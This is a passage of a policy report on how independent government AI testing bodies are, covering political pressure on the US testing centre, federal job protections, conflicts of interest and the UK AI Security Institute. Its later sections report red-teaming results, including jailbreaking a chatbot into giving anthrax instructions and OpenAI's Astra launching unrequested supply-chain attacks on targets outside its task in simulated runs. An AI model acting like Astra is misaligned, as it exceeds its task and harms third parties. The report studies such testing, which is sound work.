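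The timing of publication raises a similar problem, since an accurate finding is much less useful after the launch. British government statisticians reduce political pressure over timing by announcing release dates in advance, and the chief statistician in each department decides what to publish and when. AI testers cannot follow a regular calendar because companies finish models at irregular intervals. But they could commit, before anyone knows whether the results will be welcome, to reporting a fixed number of days after a company gives them access.

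An American government tester who published a finding without permission could not count on the constitutional right to free speech to protect her job. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled against West Point's policy of requiring civilian professors to get approval before speaking publicly about their field, according to WAMC's *Judge rules in favor of West Point law professor suing academy* (2026). Tim Bakken, the law professor who sued, argued that such a policy damages everyone's credibility because listeners cannot tell whether a professor believes what he is saying. His argument applies well to government testers, but the ruling may not cover them because they are not academics.

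Courts give public employees less protection when they speak as part of their jobs. In a case covered by CBS News' *Judge lets Pentagon move forward with firing Stars and Stripes journalists*, two journalists at a military newspaper lost their posts after giving interviews that they said the paper had approved. The judge found that they had probably spoken as employees and that the dismissals probably did not violate their rights. A government AI tester also writes her reports as an employee. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the administration has also announced plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information.

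### How secure are US officials?

A tester is more likely to refuse an improper order if she will still have a job afterwards. Her job security depends on the type of post she holds.

| Post | Protection against dismissal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Career staff who have finished probation | Dismissal only for cause, with notice, a chance to reply and usually an appeal | In force, though the Justice Department claims the president can override it for some staff |
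| Staff on probation | Very limited rights of appeal | In force, with stricter rules since April 2025 |
| Staff in Schedule Policy/Career | No appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | In force for about 8,000 people; under challenge in court |
| Heads of independent agencies | In most cases, none | Settled by the Supreme Court in June 2026 |

Probation usually lasts one or two years, so a young testing body that hires quickly may have much of its staff on probation at once. Under an executive order of April 2025, employees on probation lose their jobs unless the agency certifies, before the period ends, that keeping them would serve the public interest. A manager who disliked a tester's finding could therefore let her go by not certifying her, without accusing her of anything.

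Trump's June order moved the first group of staff into Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that the administration considers confidential or influential over policy. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions, including scientific ones such as epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, was among the five departments with the most positions listed. About 97% of the posts are at or above the highest ordinary pay grade, so the change threatens senior managers much more than junior testers. But managers sign a centre's reports and decide what it tests, and job security does little for a tester if her director can lose his job for supporting her.

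The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal employment policy, says its rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination, though enforcement is the weak point. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency, used to handle these employees' complaints of retaliation, but OPM (2026) has given that job to the agencies that employ them. A manager at Commerce who thought she had lost her post for defending a finding would have to complain to Commerce. She would also get no severance pay if the department recorded the reason as poor performance or misconduct.

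Trump's order also tells agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for staff in the new category. McKenzie reports that the American Federation of Government Employees, a union, fears managers will reward people who carry out the administration's aims and dismiss those they consider insubordinate. Bonuses for good work are common, and the order describes these as rewards for outstanding work. But the official who awards them may not consider a finding outstanding if it delays a favoured company's model.

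Several groups have sued. The Government Accountability Project argues that Congress meant the phrase about confidential and policy-making posts to cover only political appointees, of whom there were about 4,000 in a workforce of 2.3 million. Bednar also sees a plausible claim that the government took away job protections without the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires. He suspects that the administration started with senior posts because moving those is easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. The administration originally expected to move about 50,000 people. No court appears to have struck the schedule down by early December.

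The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns a different group, the heads of independent agencies. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although by statute commissioners could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six to three that this limit was unconstitutional. The president can now dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). Separately, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

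The decision does not directly affect testers at the US centre, which was never an independent agency. But it does limit what Congress could build in its place, because the president could probably dismiss the members of a new AI safety commission even if Congress gave them fixed terms. The decision may also affect career staff indirectly, because many of their appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had already allowed Trump to dismiss members of that board.

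The Justice Department has tried to extend the president's power to career staff. It dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor with "outstanding" ratings from 2019 to 2024, by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. She is the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and opponent of Trump. Furman (2026) ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* on 26 October 2026 that Congress could limit such dismissals to causes that "promote the efficiency of the service", and that her dismissal was unlawful. He wrote that *Slaughter* did not apply to officers of her rank, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*.

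The department says it will appeal, so this protection is less certain than it was two years ago. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that another judge has let a dismissed immigration judge challenge a similar firing. Comey waited 15 months for her ruling and had taken a private job long before it came. A tester in her position might eventually win back pay, but her colleagues would have spent more than a year watching what happened to someone who displeased the administration.

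### Ties to the companies

Government testers, like political leaders, might gain from a different finding. A tester may own shares in a developer, have friends there, or hope to work for it later.

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime for an official to take a substantial part in a specific government matter that would directly and predictably affect her financial interests. The law also counts the interests of her spouse, any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and any company she is negotiating with for a job. To avoid a conflict, she can sell the asset, stand aside from the matter, or in some cases obtain a waiver. If she has to sell, she can often postpone the capital gains tax. A separate ethics rule generally bars officials from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

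After a government AI tester leaves her job, she is permanently barred from representing a company before the government on a specific matter she worked on, but she can take a job at a developer whose models she tested. While she is still in government, the conflict-of-interest rules on future employment apply only once she starts looking for work at that developer. A tester who only hopes for an offer in two years has no legal conflict of interest, though she has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

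British officials must declare shares and other business interests that they could advance through their work. The Business Appointment Rules require some officials to get approval before taking an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby their former colleagues. The most senior officials face these restrictions for two years. The rules can delay a move more effectively than American rules can, but breaking them is not a crime, so they depend largely on the departing official's contract and reputation.

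Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude many capable testers, because so many of them come from the companies they would test. Suppose a centre has 20 testers, of whom five hold shares in OpenAI, four in Anthropic and three in Google. If each stands aside only from their former employer's models, 15 people can test an OpenAI model. But a damaging finding about one company can raise the value of its rivals. If the 12 shareholders therefore stand aside from all three companies' models, only eight people can test any of those models. If they sell their shares instead, all 20 can eventually take part.

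Selling equity removes an official's financial interest and lets the government keep using their expertise, so it is usually better than recusal. But it is a lot to ask of someone who has already accepted a much lower salary, and it may not end suspicion. Collin Burns lost his post leading the US centre even though he had given up his Anthropic equity.

### Paul Christiano's two roles

Paul Christiano was a senior technical adviser at the US testing centre when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described his government job in the past tense, but the OpenAI Foundation listed it as current. The Foundation said in a footnote that he would recuse himself in his government role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

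The law may have required much of this. The Foundation owns a significant stake in OpenAI's business, and section 208 treats an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors. An alarming government report on an Anthropic model could help OpenAI win customers, so it would not have been enough for Christiano to avoid only OpenAI's models. He stands aside from every evaluation, and so does not judge the company he helps to oversee or its competitors. Rival developers can also be more confident about giving the centre their unreleased models.

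This is a large loss for the centre, because evaluating models is its main technical work and Christiano had experience of it, both there and at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded. He could still advise on research or on standards for testing. But a new standard would affect OpenAI along with everyone else, and it is unclear whether that makes it "related to OpenAI". He can do little for the centre if he reads the phrase broadly, but he may help write the rules for his own company's tests if he reads it narrowly.

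Recusal also keeps officials from receiving information that might protect the public. Suppose the SSC learns that a new OpenAI model can help with a pathogen, and the company has not told the centre. Christiano would know which officials needed to hear about it. But as a director he owes the Foundation confidentiality, and as an official he has agreed to stay out of OpenAI's affairs. He could press the SSC to make the company report the danger, but he normally could not report it himself.

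Recusal also cannot erase what he already knows or change how his colleagues see him. He may have learned about rivals' models before he joined the board. Federal ethics rules forbid him to use non-public information for private gain, but nobody can easily check what influences his thinking. A junior tester who finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model may wonder whether her report will annoy a senior adviser. The footnote also applies only to his government work, so on the SSC he might have to judge OpenAI's response to a finding by his own colleagues at the centre.

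There is little sign that Christiano took the seat to defend the company. The day after he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not mention his government post, but he argued that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour outsiders can verify.

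Outsiders can check whether Christiano signed an evaluation, but not whether he discussed one informally. The centre could make his recusal more credible by publishing which projects it covers and who keeps the relevant documents from him. He could also give up the government post. The centre would lose much less from his departure now than before he joined OpenAI's board, because he already stands aside from all evaluations.

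## How has political pressure affected the US testing centre?

In July 2026 the US testing centre, where Paul Christiano was still working, got its third head since April. One of the previous two had left after four days and the other after three months. The White House had also reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. It is hard to tell how far politics explains these events, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

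| Date | On the record | From press reports |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, leaves | NIST plans to dismiss hundreds of staff on probation |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the centre and changes its mandate | Staff had earlier received instructions to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days; Chris Fall replaces him | The White House made Burns resign, possibly because of his work at Anthropic |
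| May 2026 | An announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappears from the centre's website | White House officials ordered its removal |
| June 2026 | Trump tells other agencies to design a classified test | White House officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns; the centre publishes assessments of two Chinese models | The White House forced Fall out |
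| October and November 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Senior staff start reporting to the White House |

### A new name and a narrower job

The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to develop tests that companies could use before releasing a model. Kelly, its director, had worked in Biden's White House, so the institute had political ties from the start. She left within weeks of Trump taking office. New administrations often replace their predecessors' appointees, so her departure alone doesn't show that anyone wanted different findings.

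Later that month, news outlets, citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST, the centre's parent agency, was about to dismiss up to 500 employees on probation. The institute was only about a year old, so many of its staff were probably still on probation, with very limited rights of appeal. NIST does not appear to have published how many of them it dismissed in 2025. The centre's testing continued, and in mid-2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre as small but thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

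In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. He promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The article also cites a Wired report that staff had earlier been told to reduce ideological bias in the systems they evaluated and to help expand America's position in AI.

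The centre's mandate is now to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was getting more people in the US to use AI, and the second was doing the same abroad.

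An elected government is entitled to set these priorities, but a centre that has to promote American AI abroad gains little by announcing that an American model is dangerous. Its staff may feel that conflict even if nobody mentions it.

### Two directors in four months

Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher who gave up his Anthropic equity to lead the centre, took over in April 2026 and left four days later. Some officials thought the White House had asked him to resign because of its feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

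The White House could have had a more respectable reason, since Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his recent employer. But he no longer had a financial interest in the company, and he could have stayed out of testing its models for a year. The administration also kept Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, in a senior post, so experience at a developer evidently did not disqualify everyone. However, a director who has to avoid one company's models causes more difficulty than an adviser who does.

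Burns's removal could influence later findings, because his successors know how quickly the White House can remove them. It can't have been a punishment for a finding, since he had hardly had time to produce one.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Fall had resigned, but then cited public reporting that the White House had ousted him. The Commerce official's account is plausible, and there is no public evidence that Fall left over a disputed assessment.

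Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since then. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks of Fall's resignation, but the centre still had none on 8 November and apparently none by early December. If the centre's staff disagree with the White House about a finding, the most senior person who could defend them also has to run the rest of NIST.

### The order to stop publishing

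Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials instructed the centre in June to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working together, but her published remarks neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

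The order gave other agencies a role similar to the centre's. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, said in a letter of 26 June that the order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the centre already did this work.

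Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre continue, and to let it publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on its findings, and that its public warnings about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

The centre published again within a month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model, came out on 17 July. Six days later the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. By mid-November, NIST also listed guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Its title used the term "Super Intelligence", so it probably came out after 29 September, when Trump ordered agencies to adopt that term.

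The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. Both July assessments appeared before the White House finished its testing framework in August. The halt may have ended early, it may never have covered Chinese models, or the Journal's sources may have exaggerated it.

The public now lacks published assessments of American models. Before it was renamed in 2025, the centre published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, done jointly with its British counterpart. Since then, its published assessments of individual models appear to have covered only Chinese ones. If so, this change began about a year before the reported halt. The centre does not appear to have published any model assessment since the one on Kimi K3.

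Khanna complained about a different omission, citing reports that the centre's recent evaluations no longer covered whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 had directed the centre to study this and to publish the results where appropriate. The main findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not mention it. A wish to protect American developers wouldn't explain this omission, because such results would embarrass their Chinese competitors.

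Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the leadership changes, the missing announcement and the blocked reports by 1 September. There is no sign of a public reply to him or to Budd. Five Democratic senators had also asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They addressed their letter to six officials (U.S. Senate, 2026), none of whom worked at the centre, although it tests such models for the government.

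From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, but pressure from Congress doesn't always work. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reports that Senator Ron Wyden blocked an earlier nominee to lead CISA while he waited for a report on telecommunications security. The nominee withdrew in April, and months later Wyden was still waiting for a public version of the report.

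### The move towards the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office. The Information cited a White House official, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. A Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. If that is true, the White House became involved at the Commerce Department's request, around the time Burns lost his job.

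In November, two former officials described informal reporting to the Associated Press that broadly fits this story, but neither article cites a published order. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Outsiders can't tell whether the arrangement covers only staff time and priorities or also the wording of findings.

Trump created a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. He announced on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management.

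Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that gives the group 120 days to report on civil liberties, the dangers of AI and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether companies should have to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a rule could give the testing centre information it now gets only if companies cooperate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

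No public document appears to place the centre under the Super Intelligence Force, but the centre's staff now work for an administration whose most senior members are closely involved in AI policy. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Officials who want to keep their jobs could take this as a reason to soften a summary, even without an order.

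On 29 September the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI. The change shows how much his views now affect routine work. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that both terms currently have the same legal meaning. The new wording doesn't affect test results, but it could confuse readers, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people.

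### The case for closer control

The administration mainly argues that the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI so that they can coordinate better. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed why this was needed.

The government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models supports this argument. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before export controls took it offline, and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. But the centre's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among Wiles, the Treasury secretary, business leaders and others. If the testers had worked more closely with these people, they might at least have corrected technical mistakes before the government acted.

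National security is another argument for involving the NSA. Attack methods need to be kept secret, and the NSA can compare test results with intelligence that a civilian centre may not have. But the Kimi K3 evaluation shows that testers can inform the public about a model's risks without explaining how to carry out an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

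Supporters of the move also hope for more money. The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million because the centre also received a $10 million loan spread over two years. Even with the loan, Britain's institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

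In July, Kratsios told a House committee that the centre would benefit from more resources and that it was hard to recruit experts who could earn more in private companies. A bill then before the House would give the centre $20 million a year, though the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to $100 million. Kratsios supported more funding months before anyone reported that officials would move, so it isn't clear that the centre has to give up its separate reporting line to get the money, although a White House that relies on the centre might push harder for it.

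### What critics fear

Critics worry that officials close to the president will change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of models. Testers in the White House would probably hear this argument more often, and from people with power over their careers.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Even an honest classified report would do little to help people whose bank or hospital uses a faulty model, because they could not read it.

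Leaving the centre in the Commerce Department wouldn't fully protect it either. The department exists largely to promote economic growth, a goal that can conflict with warning about a profitable product. Transformer reports that this is why some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy.

OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the centre. The company may value the centre's expertise, but it may also prefer civilian testers to security officials who might delay its releases. Its support is therefore not good evidence that the centre is independent.

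The administration could address most of these objections by letting White House officials receive briefings and help choose priorities, while NIST keeps written authority over the wording and publication date of its findings. If the White House only wants better coordination, it would lose little by agreeing to this.

### Has anyone changed a finding?

There is no public evidence that a political official has changed any of the centre's findings. The strongest allegation is that officials stopped it from publishing some of them. Withholding findings could mislead the public as badly as changing them, but it wouldn't require anyone at the centre to write something false.

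The two July assessments give some reason to trust what the centre does publish. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and matched another from February in cyber abilities. Trump had claimed that the United States was "way ahead of everybody" in AI, so a centre trying to please him would have been unlikely to report a gap of only four to six months. British testers shared responsibility for the Kimi K3 results, which would have made it harder for an American official to alter them.

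But both assessments are about Chinese models. A damaging finding about an American company the president favours would be a better test of the centre's independence, and there is no recent public example.

The developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. The centre may have reported vulnerabilities privately, or it may have found fewer because it has fewer staff. If both bodies tested the same version of a model and only the British one publicly reported a serious vulnerability, Congress would have a specific case to investigate.

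### Independence before and after 2025

| Part of independence | Before 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | A director from Biden's White House; no law protected her post | No permanent director; the White House reportedly forced out two directors in 2026 and now receives reports from staff |
| Pay and budget | $10 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
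| Access to information | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers; other agencies run the classified tests |
| Publication | Joint tests of American models with Britain | Apparently only Chinese models; a reported halt in June |
| Duty to act on a finding | None | None |

The law never made the centre independent, so the Trump administration did not have to repeal any protections. Its leadership has become less secure and it tells the public less about American models, but more companies let it test their models. Its budget has not kept up with that work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, questioned what government testing is for if the administration encourages companies to hire their own evaluators, as it did in the voluntary White House accord.

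The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill that would raise the centre's budget to $20 million, would also establish the centre in law. Transformer argues that this would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. After the Supreme Court's decision on removal, Congress might not be able to stop a president from dismissing the director. But it could require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment by a fixed date, or to tell the relevant committees in writing who had delayed it and why.

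## How independent are the British and European bodies?

Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money and staff than the US testing centre, and it has published alarming results about American models. But no statute protects it, and developers can refuse to let it test their models. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, but it is part of the European Commission, which also pursues industrial and trade policies.

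### The British institute's place in government

The British government founded the institute in 2023 as a research body without regulatory powers, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. He could do this by announcement because no law requires the institute to exist or determines where it belongs.

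The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting civil servants to use AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce working alongside the prime minister is supposed to secure AI's benefits for growth and public services. The ministers who receive the institute's warnings are therefore also responsible for spreading the use of AI.

Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credits her with building up the institute and with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the taskforce. Someone in her position can take a worrying result straight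 to the prime minister, before managers soften it. But outsiders may doubt that a person who helps promote an industry can judge its products impartially.

The director of the AI Security Institute is a civil servant, recruited on merit under the rules of the independent Civil Service Commission. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, calls for someone who can hold difficult positions with senior people when the evidence warrants it. The director is expected to stay for three years, but this binds neither side. Henry de Zoete, who had advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, held the post by September under a Labour government, so the change of governing party evidently did not rule him out.

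The institute has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of a New York Times report by Satariano and Mozur, puts its public funding at £360 million, or about $480 million. This must cover several years, since the Associated Press's comparison with the US centre implies about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A later government could just as easily cut the institute's funding.

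No law requires the institute to publish anything, and it is unclear whether its directors or a minister would make the final decision on a disputed report. On 30 November it published a letter from de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, briefing Burnham on the growing risks. They were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

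Burnham had asked them to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He was calling for an international agreement on AI safety at the time, so the letter supported his policy. Its publication is therefore little evidence of whether a prime minister would let the institute publish advice that contradicted him.

Its chair, Ian Hogarth, publicly criticised the July reorganisation, warning that civil servants leave when faced with random restructuring (Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). This is a good sign, though ministers would probably tolerate a complaint about restructuring more easily than a finding that their AI policy was dangerous.

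In September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute may simply have been busy. But if it became more independent of ministers, MPs would have to do more to hold it to account.

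MPs also worry about people who move between public posts and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford later resigned from ARIA, and Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on such moves. Clifford did not run the institute, but its testers could make a similar move.

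### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. The institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the announcement reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. A new team would work with the Home Office on crime, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

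That month Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute therefore kept its research on how people could lose control of AI. It has also continued to study subjects beyond security in the narrow sense, such as how chatbots persuade people.

Critics objected to what the institute gave up. The news site DIGIT pointed out that bias and freedom of speech had been core parts of its mission. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group, saw the change as part of a turn towards using frontier models in defence, where the models' weaknesses could threaten national security.

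Ministers are entitled to set such priorities, and there is no public evidence that they used the change to alter a finding. The greater threat to the AI Security Institute's independence may be the government's wish to work with the companies. On the day of the announcement, the government also agreed to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

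### Findings that companies may not have welcomed

Satariano and Mozur report that the institute has found serious vulnerabilities in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its testers needed about six hours to make a recent version of ChatGPT give hacking advice. They share such findings with the company that made the model, which tries to fix the problem and tells them the result.

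In a demonstration for the two reporters, testers sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. For security reasons, the New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot. Naming it could have helped attackers, but the secrecy also protected the chatbot's developer from embarrassment and left its customers unaware of the danger.

In April 2026 the institute published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. UK ministers soon used the results to warn businesses, writing in their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before. This shows how quickly a testing body close to ministers can influence them. However, Anthropic had already held Mythos back because of the same danger, so the finding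 supported the company's decision.

A September report on OpenAI's Astra was probably less welcome. The institute found that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

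OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra was dangerous in skilled hands. A model that attacks people without being told to is more embarrassing for its company, so this report is good evidence that the institute will publish bad news about a major American developer. But the testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so they needed the company's help. The report also appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's launch.

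### What voluntary access can prevent

Some developers refused the institute early access from the beginning. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a parliamentary committee found the institute had been unable to test certain models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit. The institute's access later improved. A minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations to receive both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

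The US government could also restrict this access, as became clear in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said this would let the government secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports.

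Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, explaining that only certain US organisations could have it. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee about this but added that his staff had tested Astra before its release. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). It is unclear whether Anthropic ever gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

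The American request had a defensible purpose, and the interruption seems to have been short. But the institute cannot warn the public about a model it has not seen, and it may hesitate to publish a harsh report on a company that could withhold its next model. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason, but its directors would have to consider the risk of losing access even if no company ever threatened them.

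Voluntary testing also has an advantage, because a company may show more to testers who cannot punish it, and may turn off its safeguards to help them. If the institute could impose fines, the company's lawyers might want to approve every conversation its engineers had with testers.

### The argument over a British AI law

In March 2025, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told MPs that the government still planned a law on the most powerful AI systems and promised a public consultation. By July the government's position seemed to have changed. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October.

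On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It had heard evidence that Britain divides responsibility for AI among at least 13 regulators, none of them dedicated to it. A single regulator could deal with dangers that none of these bodies covers, and people harmed by an AI system would know where to complain.

Regulators warned the committee in February that new powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A former minister argued against a single AI regulator in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He praised the institute and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, weighing them against growth and innovation. His argument is reasonable for AI in banks or hospitals, because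 financial and medical regulators know those fields, but it is less convincing for a model that can help make a pathogen, which is dangerous before any bank or hospital uses it.

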